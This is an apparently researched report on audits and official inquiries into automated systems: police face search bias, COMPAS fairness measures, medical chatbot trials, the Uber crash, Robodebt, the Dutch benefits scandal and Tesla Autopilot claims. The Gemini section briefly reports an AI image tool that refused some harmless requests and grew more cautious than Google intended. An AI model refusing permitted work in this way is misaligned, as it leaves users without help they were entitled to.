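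A false match puts a stranger in the database at risk, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the search photograph. The total number of false matches in each group therefore also depends on whom the police look for. The NPL calculated each group's share of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women would make up 9% of these candidates despite accounting for about 1% of arrests, while white men would make up 29% and account for 69% of arrests.

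The test found no false positives in 3,914 searches at 0.90, which is encouraging but less conclusive than it looks. By the 3/n rule, the true rate is below about 0.08%. But the searches used several photographs of each volunteer, and only 60 volunteers were Black women. If photographs of the same person tend to succeed or fail together, the rate for Black women could be as high as 5% by the same rule. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so the software has many more strangers it could mistake for a suspect.

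The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) did not give the threshold the police used, but stated that at the operational setting the software found the right person in over 99% of searches. In the NPL's results, that happens only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. The Home Office said the bias arose "in a limited set of circumstances" and stressed that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match. It had bought a replacement algorithm that it said police could use without significant differences between groups, and it asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Cognitec replied that the police were running an old version. *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, published by Biometric Update, noted that the database used version 5.5 when the current one was 5.9, and that according to the company, upgrades had significantly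 reduced the bias. If the upgrades did reduce it, some of the blame moves from the developer to the deployer.

In March 2026 the NPL tested another product, Corsight's Apollo 4, which police can use to scan passing crowds for people on a watchlist. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reported no statistically significant differences between groups at either threshold tested. That is a better result than Cognitec's, but it doesn't show that error rates are equal across groups. In the Cognitec test at a threshold of 0.85, the software wrongly listed someone in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for white people, and the NPL considered even that difference too small to establish with the number of volunteers it had.

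London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25, and all but ten were correct, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. Ten errors are too few to show whether the system misidentifies some groups more often than others. The error rate also depends on whether it is calculated as a share of alerts (about 0.5%) or of faces scanned (0.0003%).

### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

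Raising Cognitec's threshold to 0.90 removed the gap in false positives but exposed a gap in missed matches. At that setting, the software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers' matches, 91.3% of the white volunteers' and 86.9% of the Black volunteers'. Auditors have to decide which type of error to compare across groups, and reasonable people can disagree about that choice.

The classic dispute concerns COMPAS, software that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black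 defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe, the developer, replied that a score meant much the same whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own data support this. Of the defendants whom the software rated medium or high risk, 63% of the Black ones and 59% of the white ones reoffended.

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly. ProPublica compared how the software had rated Black and white defendants with the same outcome, while Northpointe compared how often Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended. The software can look fair on one measure and unfair on the other when one group has a higher base rate, meaning that a larger share of its members reoffend. In the Broward data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

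To illustrate the conflict, suppose the software assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants. In the first group, 500 will reoffend, and in the second, 300 will. The software flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

- In the first group it flags 500 people, of whom 300 reoffend. The other 200 are false alarms, out of 500 people who stay out of trouble, a rate of 40%.
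- In the second group it flags 300 people, of whom 180 reoffend. The other 120 are false alarms, out of 700 people who stay out of trouble, a rate of 17%.

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that the false alarm rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t, where p is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders whom the software flags. If v and t are the same for two groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ too, unless the software never raises a false alarm or flags no reoffenders. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, that no risk score can fully meet both standards unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

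A court cannot choose between the standards on mathematical grounds. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has good reason to care about the false alarm rate, and a judge needs to know what a score means. The base rates are also disputed, because the data record new criminal charges rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the difference between 51% and 39% partly reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests accurately may still be unfair as a prediction of behaviour. This is a problem for public trust, because a developer can test its product on every group, meet a defensible standard and still face a well-founded accusation of bias.

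### Testing a model and testing its users

Developers have often tested medical chatbots without any users. The usual test of a model's medical knowledge is a set of questions from doctors' licensing exams, which current models pass easily. But a member of the public with a headache does not describe it as neatly as an exam question would.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led trial, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves as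 the patient, and randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

When given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

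The transcripts show why users often didn't benefit from the models' knowledge. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, many users left it out of their final answer. This was partly understandable, because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third of the suggestions were right. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

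Tests without real users would not have revealed the problem. The researchers gave the models exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while real users scored below 20%. They also had a second AI model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and did not reliably struggle with the same scenarios. When choosing an action, they usually got a scenario right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten, whereas people's results varied.

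The trial has limits. The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have been calmer or tried less hard than someone with real chest pain. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would help real users or widen the gap between the knowledge a model contains and what people get from it.

Later tests answer only parts of that question. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 versions of ChatGPT on 45 written cases. The best version chose the right level of care 78% of the time, and newer versions were not better overall. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently a patient needed care. Their average accuracy rose from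 63.6% to 70.1% when the researchers dropped the multiple-choice format and wrote messages the way a patient might. So an artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is. But no patient had to decide what to mention in those messages or whether to believe the reply.

*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, October 2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. By the 3/n rule, no stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would affect many patients if millions used the chatbot without a physician watching. The study took place at a single hospital, had no comparison group and relied on funding from Google's parent company. It is still closer to the right kind of test than an exam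 is. None of these studies repeats the Oxford design with a current model, comparing members of the public who use it with others who do not.

### Gemini's image generator

A developer can carefully consider a wide range of people and still leave a gap, because users also differ in what they ask for. Microsoft's Tay failed in this way in 2016, as did Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024, weeks after Google enabled it to create pictures of people. Users found that Gemini produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to depict white people, as Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Google suspended the feature, according to Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (2024).

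The fault came from Google's attempt to make the feature work for everyone. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show people of more than one ethnicity when someone asked for football players or a person walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as a request for a particular kind of person or a historical setting. Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests it treated as sensitive.

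A tester who tried only general requests would have judged the tuning a success, because the failures were concentrated in a different class of request. The arithmetic of groups A and B applies here too, with types of prompt in place of groups of people. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, but did not disclose what Google had tested before launch or whether testers had requested images of Vikings. Too little testing is therefore the most likely explanation, though the public evidence for it consists of the faulty images and Google's own account. An outside audit across different kinds of request would have been stronger evidence.

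This counts as a trust crisis because Google withdrew the product, even though the pictures injured nobody. Google said it had made a technical mistake, but many critics believed it had meant to exclude white people, which Raghavan denied.

### What an audit cannot show

An auditor usually sees only a system's inputs and outputs, so an audit can measure a gap in accuracy without explaining it. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that dark skin alone might not account for the errors they found, since it may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training photographs. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) looked for the cause by testing how features such as hair affected the result. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) cites experiments in which skin type by itself made very little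 difference. Adding dark-skinned faces to the training data may therefore not help much if they all have similar hairstyles.

An audit also covers only the groups the auditor chose. The NPL compared Asian, Black and white people. Its volunteers included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, but it published no separate error rates for them. Even if the test had found no errors among those 24, the true failure rate for people of mixed or other ethnicity could still have been as high as about 12%.

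An error rate also doesn't measure how many people were harmed. The APCC (2025), which represents police and crime commissioners in England and Wales, knew of no one the biased police software had harmed, but attributed that more to luck than to design.

An audit is least able to show why an organisation left a gap in place. In the British case, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports, from internal documents, that police chiefs raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the decision the next month after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14% at the higher threshold, according to figures quoted in Briefly's repost of the story. The documents suggest that this was not a competence breach, in which police rely on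 software whose weakness they have not measured, although it looks like one from the NPL's figures alone.

The forces may have had good reason to complain. In the NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, but the test photographs were mostly clear, and stills from security cameras often are not. Poor pictures lower the similarity score even when the match is right, so the higher threshold may have removed many genuine leads, though it may equally have removed many false ones. Neither the audit nor the reported figures show how many of the lost matches were correct.

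The police had decided that extra leads were worth a higher risk of false matches, a risk that fell mostly on Black and Asian people. Few people outside the police and the Home Office had a chance to question that decision. The police had not told the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator said it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the police and the Home Office.

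## What official inquiries show about missing human oversight

Unlike audits, official inquiries can often establish who was supposed to catch a system's mistakes and why they didn't. Investigators can make an organisation hand over its emails and legal advice, and can question its staff under oath. Inquiries into a fatal crash of an Uber test car, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal each found people who could have stopped the harm, but whose organisation had made it unlikely that they would.

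### What inquiries can and cannot establish

The Australian government gave the Robodebt royal commission more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified over 303 hours of hearings, according to the commission's own account in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Few journalists or academics could gather similar evidence. Documents are especially useful for studying oversight because they record who approved the removal of a check, who objected and what answer they got. Most were also written before the failure, so they are not affected by hindsight.

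Hindsight can still bias investigators' conclusions, because they already know which warning was right when they search the files. Each inquiry also covers a single disaster, and governments do not hold inquiries into errors that a reviewer caught, so inquiries cannot show how often weak oversight leads to failure.

Inquiries also face pressure to blame someone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, does not assign fault. It explains in its report on the Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), that US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. That presumably makes companies more willing to cooperate.

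The Robodebt royal commission worked in a more political setting. Australia's Labor Party promised it before the 2022 election and set it up after winning, as The New Daily (2023) reported, and its witnesses included two former prime ministers from the other side of politics. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates corruption in the federal public sector. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the anti-corruption commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. The two commissions applied different tests, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other. But the outcome is a reason to rely on the royal commission more for what the documents contain than for what each official intended.

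### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. An operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what happened.

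| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
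| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; began a one-second hold on braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the hold, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

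Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second for the alarm to clear or the operator to act, but it didn't alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely, not to make the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

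Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham, a British research centre, ran tests with a real car and a dummy and also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's braking on, so the technical obstacle was not permanent.

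With both kinds of braking unavailable, avoiding a crash depended on the operator. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

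The operator was breaking Uber's rules, but Uber had made it easy to break them unnoticed. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car. After a new tablet made it simpler to log events, Uber cut this to one so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked hers. Uber knew that phones were a problem because it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

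Uber also knew that people crossed roads in the wrong place, and it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for them. In effect, it relied on the operator to compensate for a known gap in the software, then removed the colleague who might have noticed that she had stopped watching.

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB calls this "automation complacency". It is closely related to automation bias, but a complacent person stops paying attention to the machine's output altogether. People detect fewer failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make people worse at supervising it. The Uber operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. The NTSB had already found overreliance on automation in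 two crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance. Telling an operator to stay alert is a weak safeguard. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor within seconds when the operator looks away.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing causes and traced them to an "inadequate safety culture". The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Arizona's light regulation and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, and the company kept its test cars off public roads everywhere until December.

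The evidence for missing oversight in the Uber case is unusually good because the NTSB could measure where the operator was looking, second by second, but it covers only one trip. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents while the software was driving. In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. Nobody has published a count of how often operators took over without incident.

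### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded welfare repayments from hundreds of thousands of people based on an automated calculation that was often wrong. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared two sets of records and did some division, with no machine learning. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who says that it was "not technically an AI system" but that its lessons may still apply to AI regulation. Sun summarises the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." Officials let a faulty calculation run for four years, and they would probably do no better with a model whose workings they couldn't follow.

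The fault lay in a method called income averaging. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because their benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held only a total for the year. The software divided that total by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported, the software treated them as having under-reported.

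In an invented example with simplified benefit rules, a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reports no income and receives A$500 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Under these rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a claimant earns above A$100 a fortnight.

- Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000.
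- Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each.
- On A$1,000 a fortnight, her benefit would have been A$500 − (0.5 × A$900) = A$50.
- The software therefore treats A$450 of each payment as an overpayment, which makes a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850.

Averaging income over the year gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't, so it can show a debt for someone who owes nothing. An expert who wrote a report for the royal commission pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

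Until Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches before raising a debt, for example by asking an employer for pay records. The Department of Human Services, which designed the scheme, replaced most of this work by asking recipients to explain the difference. If they could not show that the inference was wrong, the department demanded the money. A lawyer quoted by LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, said this moved the burden of proof from the welfare agency to the people it paid. The burden was heavy because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year and few people keep payslips that long.

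Ministers approved the scheme without knowing how it worked. According to the royal commission's findings, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, the proposal sent to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the Department of Social Services' advice that using it in this way was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

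By the end of 2016, critics had publicly questioned the scheme's accuracy and suggested it was illegal, and in January 2017 the department paused it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, opened an inquiry and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled that inquiry. Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes, but the department kept using it. In 2018 the head of Human Services raised doubts about the scheme's legality with the department's chief lawyer. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only after its Solicitor-General advised in September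 2019 that parts of the process broke the law.

Robodebt had overseers, including a Cabinet committee and an Ombudsman, but officials withheld information these overseers needed, which makes it an integrity breach as well as a failure of oversight. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Scott Morrison, who had sponsored the scheme as social services minister, apologised for it as prime minister in June 2020, according to APRA (2024).

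Reports of the scheme's cost vary, partly because some add cancelled debts to money actually paid. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported. It collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily. SBS put the government's 2020 class action settlement at A$1.8 billion, most of which reversed the debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the settlement payments people received in 2022 at about A$112 million.

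The claimants' lawyers later appealed, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people will share the compensation, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), or an average of A$3,800 each. Some will wait until at least mid-2028 for an individual assessment. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, far more than the government collected.

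### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. It paid the benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had met the conditions. If it found a fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority refused many of them a payment plan because it had labelled their conduct deliberate or grossly negligent, and some lost their homes.

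From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021) reported in *Xenophobic Machines* that the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It also found that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. They therefore had little information beyond the score when they reviewed a case. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality was discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations.

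The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the rules, and the officials' harsh reading of them, determined what happened next. In the best-known group of cases, a fraud team, not the model, selected about 300 families and stopped their payments because it suspected the childminding agency they all used. The model therefore contributed to the harm to some victims but not to others, which many accounts of an "algorithm scandal" leave out.

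The tax authority received clear warnings in 2017. The national ombudsman criticised its treatment of the families in that group and recommended compensation. One of the authority's own lawyers also advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside, and it did not become public until 2020. Parents could appeal to the courts, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment.

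A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and published its findings in December 2020 as *Unprecedented Injustice*. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government offered victims at least €30,000 each and resigned on 15 January 2021. The resignation is one of the clearest political consequences of any case involving an algorithm, but it is weaker evidence of lost trust than it seems, because an election was already due two months later and the prime minister's party won it.

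### Automation bias and the UK English tests

In February 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* showed organised cheating in an English test that many foreign students took to get a UK visa. Fluent speakers took the spoken part for candidates. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what followed in its *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019). Educational Testing Service (ETS), the US organisation behind the test, used voice recognition software to look for the same voice under different names. The software flagged 88% of about 66,000 recordings from the UK and overseas. Two ETS listeners then checked each match. ETS reported that they confirmed 58% of the matches and had at least some doubt about the other 42%.

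Many accounts give a different figure. Hoffmann writes that the software flagged 97% of recordings and that reviewers still classed more than half of these as invalid. According to the National Audit Office, 97% was the share of UK tests that ETS classed as "invalid" (58%) or "questionable" (39%) after reviewers had finished listening. By then, ETS had also reclassified some results to fit the pattern at the centre where the test was taken. Either figure should have led someone to ask whether the software was working properly.

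Hoffmann believes that automation bias probably influenced the listeners, along with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one is given. If so, having two listeners offered less protection than it seemed to. Suppose each listener wrongly accepts one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one false match in a hundred. But if they make the same mistakes because the software's answer influences both, they will accept one in ten, the same as one listener alone.

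The evidence for automation bias in this case is mixed, although the case is often cited as a plain example of it. The listeners doubted 42% of the matches, so they were not simply approving whatever the software produced. There was also large-scale fraud. By 2019 the courts had convicted 25 people of organising it, and 92% of the candidates with invalid results had scores that indicated fluent English, a higher share than one would expect among ordinary students. So many of the confirmed matches were probably correct.

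ETS could have measured the bias by mixing in recordings from people known to have taken their own tests and counting how many the listeners wrongly confirmed. It used no such control group and ran no pilot for this test. In 2015, an expert for the National Union of Students suggested that the software might be wrong in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. An expert for the Home Office, which runs the UK visa system, put the share of innocent people well below 1%. Neither expert knew what software ETS had used. The National Audit Office also noticed that 100 of the invalid speaking tests had scores too low for a study visa, which would be unexpected if fluent stand-ins had taken them.

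The record shows automation bias more clearly in the Home Office as an institution than in the listeners. In June 2014 the Home Office sent five civil servants to ETS, where they listened to a small number of recordings. None of them had expertise in voice recognition. The department then spent two years revoking the visas of people with invalid results before it commissioned an independent opinion. The National Audit Office saw no evidence that the department had looked for people whom ETS had wrongly accused.

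As in Robodebt, the accused had to prove their innocence. One student had bank records placing him in London on the day of his test, while the Home Office's letter said he had taken it in Leicester. Officials told him this proved nothing, because he could have used a stand-in. By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, about 2,500 of them by force, although some may have left for unrelated reasons. People with invalid or questionable results won about 40% of the initial appeals that the courts decided. Many had appealed on other grounds, such as having a family in Britain, so this figure doesn't show how many were innocent. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. In 17% of these the person had proved their innocence, and in another 57% the cheating was not proven. According to the BBC's *The English test that ruined thousands of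 lives* (2022), the Home Office kept trying to remove people despite knowing of serious concerns about ETS's conduct and flaws in its data.

### The Minab school strike

Much less is known about a more recent case, which has no published official account. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's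 model Claude. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but without knowing how many people reviewed them or what they saw, outsiders cannot tell whether the human decision was a real check.

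### Whether a human overseer is the answer

Two scholars have argued that the natural remedy for each of these failures, putting a person in charge of the system or strengthening the role of the person already there, can make matters worse.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human nearest to an automated system tends to absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a collision, the blamed person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

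The operator's own fault weakens Elish's argument. She was watching television instead of the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive person could probably have prevented the death. The argument would be stronger if the operator had been watching the road and had relied on the car's alert, which came a fifth of a second before impact. But her fault doesn't settle how responsibility should be divided, since Uber had removed her colleague, switched off the Volvo's braking and neglected to check her recordings. Robodebt shows that senior people can be blamed too. The scheme had removed most of the junior staff who might have taken the blame, and the inquiries concentrated on ministers and senior officials.

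*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the policies wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms in these ways, when research suggests they mostly can't. People defer to bad advice, overrule good advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is.

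Green then argues that such rules can do harm. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can point to the official who signs off each decision, and critics lose their best objection. The rule makes the system look legitimate without making it safer. The UK Home Office defends its biased face search software by saying that people check every match. That defence is open to this criticism unless the Home Office can show how often those checks catch an error. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency went ahead.

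Some who accept much of Green's evidence draw a milder conclusion. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI overseers could work under rules similar to those democracies already use to manage unreliable decision-makers, such as requiring officials to give reasons, decide in groups and serve limited terms. Uber's changes after the crash similarly provide for someone to notice when the operator's attention fails. The English tests also suggest that imperfect checks can be better than none. ETS's listeners raised doubts about nearly 25,000 matches, and people whose results were only questionable kept their existing visas.

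Review by institutions can fail too, which is a harder problem for Green. Robodebt passed a Cabinet committee and an Ombudsman's investigation, and Dutch courts upheld the tax authority's demands for years. Australian officials defeated the review by withholding information, and they might have done the same to a public one. Green's proposal would still improve on Australia's process, because it would make the agency publish its evidence in advance. Anyone with irregular earnings and a year's payslips could then have shown that averaging gave the wrong answer.

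## What court and regulatory cases show about overstated capability

People supervise a machine less carefully when they believe it can work without them, so an exaggerated claim can make them less likely to catch its mistakes. Courts and regulators keep the best records of such claims because they have to compare what a company told its customers with what the product did. Their cases often show that a company promised too much, but less often that the promise hurt anyone. The link between promise and harm is uncertain even in the fatal crash case that led to a $243 million verdict against Tesla.

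### How a claim outgrows a system

Exaggeration often begins with a true result, and it can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. Engineers get a system to work under narrow conditions, and the company films a demonstration under conditions at least as easy. Marketers then choose a name or slogan that leaves out those conditions. Eventually a customer relies on the product in a situation nobody tested.

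Tesla's Autopilot is a set of features that steer a car within its lane and keep it a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, collects evidence on how Tesla described Autopilot. In the owner's manual, Tesla wrote that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver", conditions that the name "Autopilot" does not convey. In a commercial, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one of its cars crashed during filming.

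George McGee, who bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. It is unclear where he got that idea. Nobody produced evidence that he had seen the commercial or heard the claims of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. He testified that he had looked at information about the car and had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving without their hands on the wheel.

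Tesla had commissioned a survey in Germany on whether Autopilot confused drivers, and 47 of the 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. That figure may understate the problem, because such a survey could have missed McGee's misunderstanding. He knew that his car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it, but he wrongly expected it to rescue him if he stopped paying attention.

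### The US legal test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, set out its test in a 1983 policy statement. A claim or an omission is deceptive if:

- it is likely to mislead consumers,
- those consumers are behaving reasonably in the circumstances, and
- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it.

The FTC judges a company's claims by the overall impression they give, so a literally true sentence can still be deceptive, and small print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone was harmed. The law allows puffery, which is boasting too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, such as "the best car in the world".

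Under a 1984 FTC policy, companies must also have a "reasonable basis" in evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. A company that advertises a particular level of proof, such as a test result, must have at least that much. This duty matters a great deal for AI products because outsiders often cannot test the version on sale, but the FTC can ask the company for its tests. If the company has none, the claim is unlawful even if it later proves true.

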